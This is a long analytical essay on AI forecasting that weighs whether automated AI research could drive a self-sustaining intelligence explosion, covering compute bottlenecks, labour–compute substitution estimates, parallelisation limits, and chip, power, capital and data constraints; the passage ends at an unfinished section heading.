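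For software, the weak-links view predicts that releases and use will keep lagging far behind code. The view would be hard to defend if companies removed human reviewers, released much more software that people used, and, a few years later, had no more failures than before. A higher elasticity with each new generation of tools would be earlier evidence against it. If code multiplied again and releases hardly increased, that would count against the expectation that coding ability will transform the economy by itself, but it would not show that AGI was far off.

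"AI as normal technology" is harder to test because Narayanan makes an exception for a future discontinuity. Without that exception, its boldest claim is that large economic effects take decades even after methods improve. That claim would be refuted if several large occupations, including some with strict safety rules, were automated within a few years of a capable product becoming available. The short-timeline view is hard to test for a similar reason, since its supporters can always say that today's AI can't yet do the whole job. That defence would become less plausible if models passed every available test of remote work for several years and companies that wanted to use them still couldn't leave them to do the work unsupervised.

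## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute

The shortest forecasts assume that AI will speed up its own development, with each round of improvement taking less time than the last. A company that automated its research could soon run far more AI researchers than it has human ones, but it couldn't add the chips needed to test their ideas nearly as quickly. If AI researchers can get much more out of the chips a company already has, superhuman AI could follow an automated coder within a year or so. Otherwise, progress will depend on how fast compute grows.

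AI companies already use AI throughout their research. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Both groups may be describing the same feedback loop between AI and AI research but disagreeing about how strong it is.

### How strong the loop has to be

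*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong the feedback loop between AI and AI research must be for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

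Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A self-sustaining acceleration requires:

φ + c × d > 1

φ, c and d are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. φ measures how better algorithms affect the amount of further improvement researchers make each year without help from AI. c measures how better algorithms affect AI's capabilities, and d measures how those capabilities affect yearly improvement. The effect of the loop through AI is c × d.

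The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the current level. Suppose algorithms become 1% better. If the yearly improvement also rises by 1%, the growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If it rises by more than 1%, the growth rate increases. In traditional industries, φ is well below 1, so research needs more and more people to maintain the same growth rate. If φ were 0.4 for AI, the loop would have to add more than 0.6 to pass the threshold.

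Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into quantities that are easier to estimate:

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort grows by 1%. Research effort combines people, AI researchers and experiment compute. With AI capabilities measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, e is the percentage by which research effort grows for each extra point, and c is the number of points that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to triple every year, and they found c to be about 0.065. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

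To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, while a gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

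This conclusion depends heavily on r. The threefold yearly improvement is a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole development process. With a tenfold improvement and the same growth in research effort, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below their estimate of 9%. Other uncertainties could strengthen the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would be only 4% a point. Research effort has probably grown faster since companies began to use coding agents heavily, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

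The 9% is also an average, and the latest gains may be larger. If Claude's help had raised productivity by only 30% over the first eight points, the gain over the last eight would be about 15% per point, close to the threshold. So the calculation is reasonable evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration over the whole period, but it can't show how far away one is.

### What could weaken the loop

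The loop could weaken as it runs. If AI can do only part of the research, a shortage of people to do the rest will limit progress, however many AI researchers there are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating gains in efficiency, which let AI do more of the tasks it can already do, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Gains in capability can remove the shortage of human labour. The model leaves out experiment compute, which the paper acknowledges could also be a bottleneck.

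Data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most supposed progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text a model learns from. Filtering is probably a one-time gain, but AI may be able to help produce other data, such as practice problems for reinforcement learning.

AI may also be much better at improving some algorithms than others, which would make progress come in spurts. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's compute, and AI finds improvements to only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would only halve. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, one that already uses chips at 50% of their potential can at most double in efficiency.

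These limits could also mean that AI progress accelerates in only a narrow set of abilities. An AI that excelled at making training more efficient might speed up that work enormously but improve slowly at jobs whose results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would speed up progress toward automated AI research but might not bring AGI closer.

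### The case for a software-only explosion

The main argument that software alone could be enough comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research group Forethought. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI-run software research makes AI progress accelerate while the stock of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all the research at an AI company, the company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would immediately become much faster, and whether it then kept accelerating would depend on the return to research.

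Davidson defines this return by asking how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. It is the same quantity as r above. Suppose AI does all the research and every doubling of software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 2, software doubles after total effort has grown by a factor of 1.41. Because the number of researchers has also doubled, the next doubling takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long as the last. The same calculation for other values gives:

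| Return to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings, if the first takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |

The last row is close to the pace in the model behind *AI 2027*, and the first is close to the pace in the later AI Futures Model with Lifland's central values. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, so modest disagreements about r lead to very different forecasts.

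Eth and Davidson estimated the return by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. In one example, the computing power needed to run the best image-recognition systems at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. Across several fields, they found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, so r was probably above 1.

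Counting only researchers as research effort probably overstates r. AI companies also had more compute for experiments each year, and some of the progress may have come from that. If it did, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't achieve the historical return. Cunningham and colleagues include experiment compute in research effort, and their central value for r is 1.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden gave a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would fit more than three years' worth of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten years' worth. They measured this against the recent pace of progress from compute and software combined. Both probabilities assume that AI has already automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that, without that assumption,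 experts surveyed in August 2025 gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple its pace by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%.

The two sides use much of the same evidence about returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* says that both Forethought papers rely heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, although Besiroglu expects slow progress. The two sides disagree more about whether AI researchers need more chips.

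Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls scarce compute one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Eth and Davidson consider two versions of the objection: fixed compute limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new model could take months. They answer that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continues, a company could run more experiments on the same chips and finish each training run sooner. This answer works only if experiments can stay the same size while the best models improve.

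### What companies' spending says about substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If it is above 1, an explosion is possible when the return to research is high enough. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, and an explosion is possible only if φ is above 1. In that case human researchers could have started one without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

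They estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became cheaper relative to staff. If the wage rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a company responds by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. The main estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute easy to substitute for each other.

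Because larger models may need larger experiments, Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

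The same history can give an elasticity above or below 1, depending on whether the estimate counts compute or near-frontier experiments. Suppose a company's staff grows tenfold while its research compute and the training compute of its best model both grow 1,000-fold. Compute per employee has risen 100-fold. If compute has become ten times cheaper relative to wages, the elasticity is log 100/log 10, or 2. But each near-frontier experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company can run as many of these experiments as before, which is a tenth as many per employee. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is log 10/log 100, or 0.5.

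We can't tell from the data which description is right, partly because companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption also helps explain why the second version fits the data almost perfectly, since they used training compute to predict figures that they had calculated from training compute.

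The one-third figure is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define the categories differently. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity if it stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates in several ways:

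| Sample or method | Counting raw compute | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wages predicted from local wage levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the first five rows as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line. Neither that figure nor the 1.49 is statistically distinguishable from 1. The sample size is also slightly inconsistent, since the main regressions use 27 company-years but the years they list for the four companies add up to 25. With so few observations and so many assumptions, the paper supports the claim that the answer depends on the size of experiments better than it supports any particular elasticity.

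An elasticity slightly below 1 would still allow a large burst of progress. At 0.89, with equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour would multiply research effort by about 325. Getting near that limit would take an enormous workforce, since 1,000 times as much labour would multiply research effort by only 16. If labour's weight were a third, roughly the share of model development costs that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to researchers' pay, the limit would be about 30, and 1,000 times as much labour would multiply research effort by about 6.

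A reader of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* objects that such calculations assume companies now have about the right mix of labour and compute. In a world with the same chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee, the formula would suggest that even billions of superintelligent researchers could add little. Yet the staff of today's companies clearly achieve far more than that one researcher could. If compute has grown faster than labour and good researchers are now the scarcer input, labour should get a larger weight in the formula, and the ceiling is higher. How companies divide their spending between the two is some evidence against this, because a company that badly needed researchers should be willing to spend more on them.

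### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Researchers could avoid needing near-frontier experiments by testing ideas on small models and predicting how they will work on large ones. If tests at a thousandth of the size of the best model were equally informative, a company could run 1,000 times as many. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed factor of 1,000 wouldn't remove the ceiling, because experiments would still have to grow as models did. But if AI researchers kept getting better at such predictions, the number of useful experiments could grow even with a fixed supply of chips.

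Recent evidence suggests that experiments on small models miss some algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Some improvements therefore help only at large scale, where experiments need much more compute. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until a company had enough training compute to use them.

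But developers may have found such algorithms because they were looking for them. A company that expects ten times as much compute next year has little reason to search for methods that work best on its current chips. AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute would have a strong reason to search for those methods, though nobody knows how much they would find.

### Amdahl's law and *AI 2027*

Steve Newman, who blogs about AI, made a broader argument in April 2025 in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* first estimates how long human researchers would take to reach each milestone with no help from AI and no growth in compute. It then divides these times by AI's expected speed-up. The median estimates after the superhuman coder are:

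| Step | Time for human researchers | Speed-up at the start | Speed-up at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 25 |
| To an AI researcher vastly better than any human | 19 years | 25 | 250 |
| To superintelligence in every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 | 2,000 |

These steps add up to about 117 years of human research. They would take 22 months at the starting speed-ups and about three months at the final ones.

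Newman objected that speed-ups this large require AI to accelerate almost everything. AI development also includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. By Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up is impossible if even 0.05% of the original work still takes as long as before. He noted that engineers often run into this limit when they try to make a system only twice as fast.

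The *AI 2027* forecasters had anticipated part of this. They argued that if researchers spend half their time implementing experiments and AI can't speed that up, AI could still more than double progress by choosing much better experiments. Newman replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but AI research involves many activities that can't all compensate for one another. He also expected AI to develop good judgement about experiments later than the ability to implement them.

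Several commenters on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* pointed out that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to be at least as good as people at every research task that would otherwise hold up the work, not just the tasks in a typical researcher's job. Newman agreed in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, and withdrew his claim that tasks AI was bad at would limit progress after each milestone. But he said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach.

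That correction leaves compute as the main obstacle. One commenter compared AI research with pure mathematics, which needs almost no experiments. A billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all working 1,000 times faster, would presumably advance mathematics more than 1,000 times faster. The commenter also thought better research taste could make experiments on the same compute over 100 times more useful. The best employee at an AI company is perhaps ten times better at using compute than the median one, so an AI two such gaps above the best employee would be 100 times better than that employee.

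The size of this effect depends on a guess about how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's. The AI Futures Model uses a factor of about 4, so two gaps of that size would multiply the value of experiments by 16 instead of 100. Both calculations also assume that taste can keep improving at the same rate far beyond human level. The need for experiments would eventually limit even an excellent judge of ideas, because some results can't be predicted without a test.

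Newman still doubts the largest speed-ups, partly because nobody had listed everything that goes into making a new model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) announced a proposed classification of AI research tasks for tracking which ones have yet to be automated. A complete list would help show whether AI's contribution is spreading across the whole job or growing only in the parts it already does well.

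### Work that has to happen in order

Even unlimited chips wouldn't let a company do all its research at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, Epoch AI, July 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

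Standard models allow for some wasted effort when many people work at once, but they don't limit how much adding researchers can speed up progress. In a typical model, 100 times as many researchers might make progress 10 times as fast, and a million times as many might make it 1,000 times as fast. Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. This limit rises as people develop better tools for dividing and combining work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

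The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the ceiling never matters. If they improve faster than the technology itself but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automated research raises the growth rate only once.

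In AI research, the ceiling comes partly from experiments that have to wait for earlier computations. More chips can run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes faster chips or better methods. The researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work. Trammell points out that copies of the same AI share the same biases, so a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr.

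AI researchers have advantages here as well. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and developers could eventually make the copies think differently from one another. Trammell expects automation to raise the ceiling a great deal at first and says the limits may not delay an explosion at all. Hardly anyone has measured these limits. Still, his argument weakens the common inference that because research has had a high return historically, a suddenly enormous workforce would get the same return.

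The time needed to train a new model is a related limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how each gain in AI's research ability leads to further gains in its successors. If each gain leads to another 1.5 times as large, but the new gain takes six months to appear in a model, then extra progress can double only about every ten months, however much research the company does. Faster doubling requires shorter development cycles or larger gains from each cycle.

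### What the companies report

Most direct evidence about AI's contribution to AI research comes from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collected several of their measures:

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their productivity with Claude | About 4 times higher |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times more |
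| How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI | 100 times higher after six months |

None of these measures how much faster the research itself went. Lines of code are especially weak evidence, since in the GitHub data they grew more than ten times as much as published releases. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey of technical workers, self-reported gains ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold.

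The research decisions are more relevant to scarce compute, because choosing better experiments saves compute. Anthropic reported that Claude won 64% of comparisons with the company's own researchers, but that doesn't show how much compute the better choices would save. Small improvements in most decisions could matter less than rare insights that make many experiments unnecessary.

OpenAI's figure shows where the company thinks its chips are most useful. Because a share can't exceed 100%, AI coding must have used at most 1% of research compute at the start. OpenAI then devoted a much larger share to AI workers, leaving a smaller share for experiments and other research. This suggests that more AI labour was worth having even when experiment compute was scarce. But the company may have been correcting a severe shortage of AI labour, in which case the benefit could shrink quickly as the share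 rises.

METR later found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had become 1.3 to 3 times faster. This is better evidence because METR examined results as well as effort, though it still relied on Anthropic's data. Even an accurate measure of faster progress wouldn't show that the loop can sustain itself. In Burtsev's model, a company can progress quickly by adding compute and staff while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, and it can also cross the threshold for a self-sustaining loop before anyone notices an acceleration.

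Companies could publish more useful figures without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the shares of spending that go to people, data, experiments and AI workers, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

### An experiment that would separate the views

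Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the elasticity directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Doing this with human researchers would be expensive, but companies could vary the number of AI agents instead. A cheaper but less reliable option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

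The teams would have to differ a lot, since doubling labour alone gives nearly the same result at very different elasticities. With equal weights, the constant-elasticity formula predicts these amounts of effective research:

| AI labour | Experiment compute | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | 10 times more | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 times more | Normal | 2.0 | 30 |
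| 100 times more | 10 times more | 18 | 43 |

Giving ten times the compute to a team with 100 times as many AI agents should make it about nine times more productive if labour can't easily replace compute, but less than 50% more productive if it can.

The experiment should also vary the deadline. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language-model program, train more efficiently. The point at which extra agents stopped helping would show the limit on parallel work. Researchers could then see whether better coordination software moved that point.

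A well-defined task like NanoGPT would still favour AI, because a program can score it and each test takes little compute. Developers would also need to try the resulting improvements on much larger models. If most of them still worked, small experiments could replace many large ones, and fixed compute would limit progress less. If most failed, AI researchers would need to run tests at near-frontier scale, and adding more researchers would help little until the company had more chips.

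## Whether the inputs behind the trends can keep growing

AI companies have never had to work with a fixed stock of chips for long. Their computing power, budgets and research staff all grew quickly while time horizons were rising. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, estimates that training compute grows more than fourfold a year. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Anyone who extends a capability trend into the future assumes that such growth will continue, or that something else will make up for a slowdown.

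### Fitting capability to the calendar or to compute

A forecaster can fit time horizons to the date, so that they double every fixed number of months, or to compute, so that they grow by a fixed factor each time compute grows tenfold. If compute has doubled at regular intervals, both fits describe the past equally well, but their forecasts differ once compute growth speeds up or slows down.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, fitted horizons to compute. Their model has two equations:

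H = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

H is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. F is an unknown function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ determines how much extra experiment compute helps. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency in this model grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. Since compute and horizons both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

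Halving a growth rate here means halving the number of doublings per year, so fourfold yearly growth becomes twofold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the horizon rises with the 0.454 power of effective compute and that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows 14-fold, and the horizon grows by 14^0.454, or 3.3-fold. The table shows what happens when compute growth halves, depending on whether algorithmic progress slows too:

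| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 9 months |
| 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.8-fold | 14 months |

The last row follows from the assumption that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research, which rules out a software-only explosion. If the model also includes human researchers, whose numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A sudden supply of AI researchers could reduce the slowdown much more, if they can make up for scarce experiment compute.

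The steady growth of compute and horizons doesn't show that one caused the other. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes trained using the same algorithms. Models with more training compute had longer horizons, and a single power law explained about 91% of the variation within the families. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the result as decisive, because the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

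They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With these, a month-long horizon at 50% success is projected for 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success is projected seven years later than the old trend implied. If the slight levelling-off is real, the delays would be longer.

Later milestones suffer more because a larger part of the journey happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's release in February 2026, and every eight months from January 2028:

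| Horizon | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours at 50% success | May 2027 | May 2027 | None |
| 167 hours at 80% success | June 2028 | December 2028 | 6 months |
| 2,000 hours at 50% success | July 2028 | February 2029 | 7 months |
| 2,000 hours at 80% success | September 2029 | May 2031 | 20 months |

A slowdown in 2028 would have little effect on Kokotajlo's forecast of an automated coder in 2027, but it could add years to a forecast of AI that must do long tasks reliably.

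Neither approach fits the years since 2024 well. Horizons have been doubling about every four months, instead of every seven as Whitfill and colleagues assumed. One reason is the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. 80,000 Hours says it now takes up more than half of training compute, so its share can no longer double. Fitting horizons to compute on the older data would have missed this speedup, while fitting them to calendar time on the recent data assumes that it will continue.

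### Faster or slower around 2030

80,000 Hours argues that the drivers of recent progress can continue until at least 2028: larger training runs, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and better software for agents. All of them need more compute and more researchers every year, but neither compute nor the number of researchers can keep growing at the present rate much beyond 2030. So by about 2028–2032, either AI will be earning enough money and doing enough research to sustain progress, or progress will slow.

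80,000 Hours estimates that compute growth could fall to about 50% a year, and that AI progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. If the research workforce also stopped growing quickly, it would take five to seven. In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, slowing compute growth from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year makes progress take 3.4 times as long, so the same two years of progress would take nearly seven years.

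This is why some forecasts put a lot of probability on AGI arriving before 2030 and little on each year after that. Suppose a forecaster borrows Erdil's approach and treats each of the next 12 factors of ten in effective compute as equally likely to be the one that is enough for AGI. Effective compute is growing about 12-fold a year by 80,000 Hours' figures, which is slightly more than one factor of ten. Three years at this rate would give a 27% chance of AGI. If compute and algorithms then each improved only 1.5-fold a year, the following ten years would add 29 percentage points, and the chance per year would fall from 9% to 3%.

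80,000 Hours assigns a probability of roughly 40% to transformative AI arriving in the next few years, 30% to it arriving after that but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including much later dates. It warns that these numbers could easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

The steep fall after 2030 depends on treating effective compute as the main bottleneck to AGI. Someone who thinks the main bottleneck is years of real-world data, or robots and factories, has less reason to think AGI is especially likely in the next three years. Progress could also take a third course, in which AI helps with research just enough to offset the slower growth of compute, and the old trend outlasts its original causes.

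### Chips and memory

Chip supply is still growing fast. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in its third quarter and forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next, according to the German market report *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026). But part of the growth has come from factory capacity that used to make phone chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all AI chips. After that share doubles, output could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories.

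New chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that even at maximum output, ASML might support growth of only 20% a year in world chip production from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, total computing power would grow by 56% a year, whereas it now at least triples each year. This would be the most severe slowdown in any of the inputs, and one of the harder ones to fix quickly with money.

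Companies could increase the supply of AI chips by spending more money early enough. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the past five years, a small sum compared with what AI companies would pay for more chips if their revenue reached trillions of dollars. But a war in Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories, could halt the production of new AI chips for years, although companies could continue to use the ones they have.

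The cost of memory is already a problem. Microsoft's finance chief expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because memory and storage have become more expensive, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手* (2026) from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. When prices rise, the same budget buys less computing power, so spending grows faster than computing power.

### Electricity and finished data centres

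If AI chips keep selling at the current rate, they will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, according to 80,000 Hours. A RAND estimate is about twice that. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would take the share to 40% or more, which would require building an enormous number of power stations very quickly. Electricity could become a severe limit at about the same time as chips.

A shortage of electricity should be easier to relieve than the shortage of lithography machines, because no single company controls the supply. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the usual price. Higher prices would encourage companies to build more generating capacity, but they would still need permits and skilled workers.

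In October, companies reported a shortage of finished data centres. Microsoft had planned to spend $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. The delays could reflect a lack of power, equipment or builders, so they are only indirect evidence about electricity supply. The effect on the industry was also small. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, less than 1% of the four largest spenders' combined plans.

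Other companies still expect to build quickly. Oracle says it will add seven gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next few years, enough power for about five million American homes, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

### Spending and revenue

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that capital spending by nine large cloud companies will rise 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and another 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion.

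A 60% rise would be huge in dollars, but growth would be slower in percentage terms. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the computing power added each year would grow about 3.1-fold in 2026 and 2.4-fold in 2027. If the growth of horizons slowed in proportion, a doubling time of four months would become a little over five. That slowdown would be mild, though higher memory prices could make it worse.

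Companies can no longer pay for all this investment from their own earnings. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were short by $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. The four largest spenders lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting their results. Oracle expects its investment to peak by its 2028 financial year and fall the year after.

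Capital doesn't limit progress yet, because investors are still providing it. But it could become a limit sooner than chips or electricity, because investors can change their minds within weeks. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in technology shares as investors began to doubt that debt-funded data centres would pay off quickly enough.

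Revenue could remove the doubt. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI developers at around $100 billion a year and finds that its growth has accelerated, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. Another 5.5-fold rise would bring it to about $550 billion, roughly a third of TrendForce's spending forecast for 2027. This comparison overstates the shortfall, since data centres last for years and also serve other customers, but it shows how much more growth the builders are counting on.

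Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that revenue growth can pay for compute. In the first half of 2025, the company spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, twice its revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

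However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing. That is 17 years of revenue at the second-quarter rate. The payments will be spread over many years, but the company can afford them only if its revenue keeps rising steeply. Mowshowitz reports that growth slowed in the third quarter and expects it to pick up again. A long slowdown of the kind Erdil predicted would leave the industry with commitments it couldn't meet, and the next generation of models would have less compute than the trend implies.

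### Training data and practice tasks

A shortage of text once looked likely to stop the growth of training. 80,000 Hours thinks reinforcement learning has largely solved this problem for work with checkable answers. A developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. The new model can solve harder problems, which provide more training data. To train agents, developers build simulated workplaces, called environments, in which a program can check whether the agent has finished its task. Better environments have been a major source of recent progress.

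Data may already be limiting progress on work that nobody can check quickly. A business strategy can take years to succeed or fail, and a good outcome may owe more to luck than to the strategy. Longer tasks also provide less feedback for the same compute, because a developer can run only a thousandth as many attempts if each one uses a thousand times as much. Data and compute are therefore partly the same bottleneck, and slower growth in compute would make it harder to train models on long tasks.

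Developers hope to ease the shortage in two ways. Skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to other work, as when OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning without any apparent training in it. AI could also grade the work of other AIs, because a good strategy is easier to recognise than to invent. But the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues did not settle whether AI graders can recognise good research.

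### When companies choose to slow down

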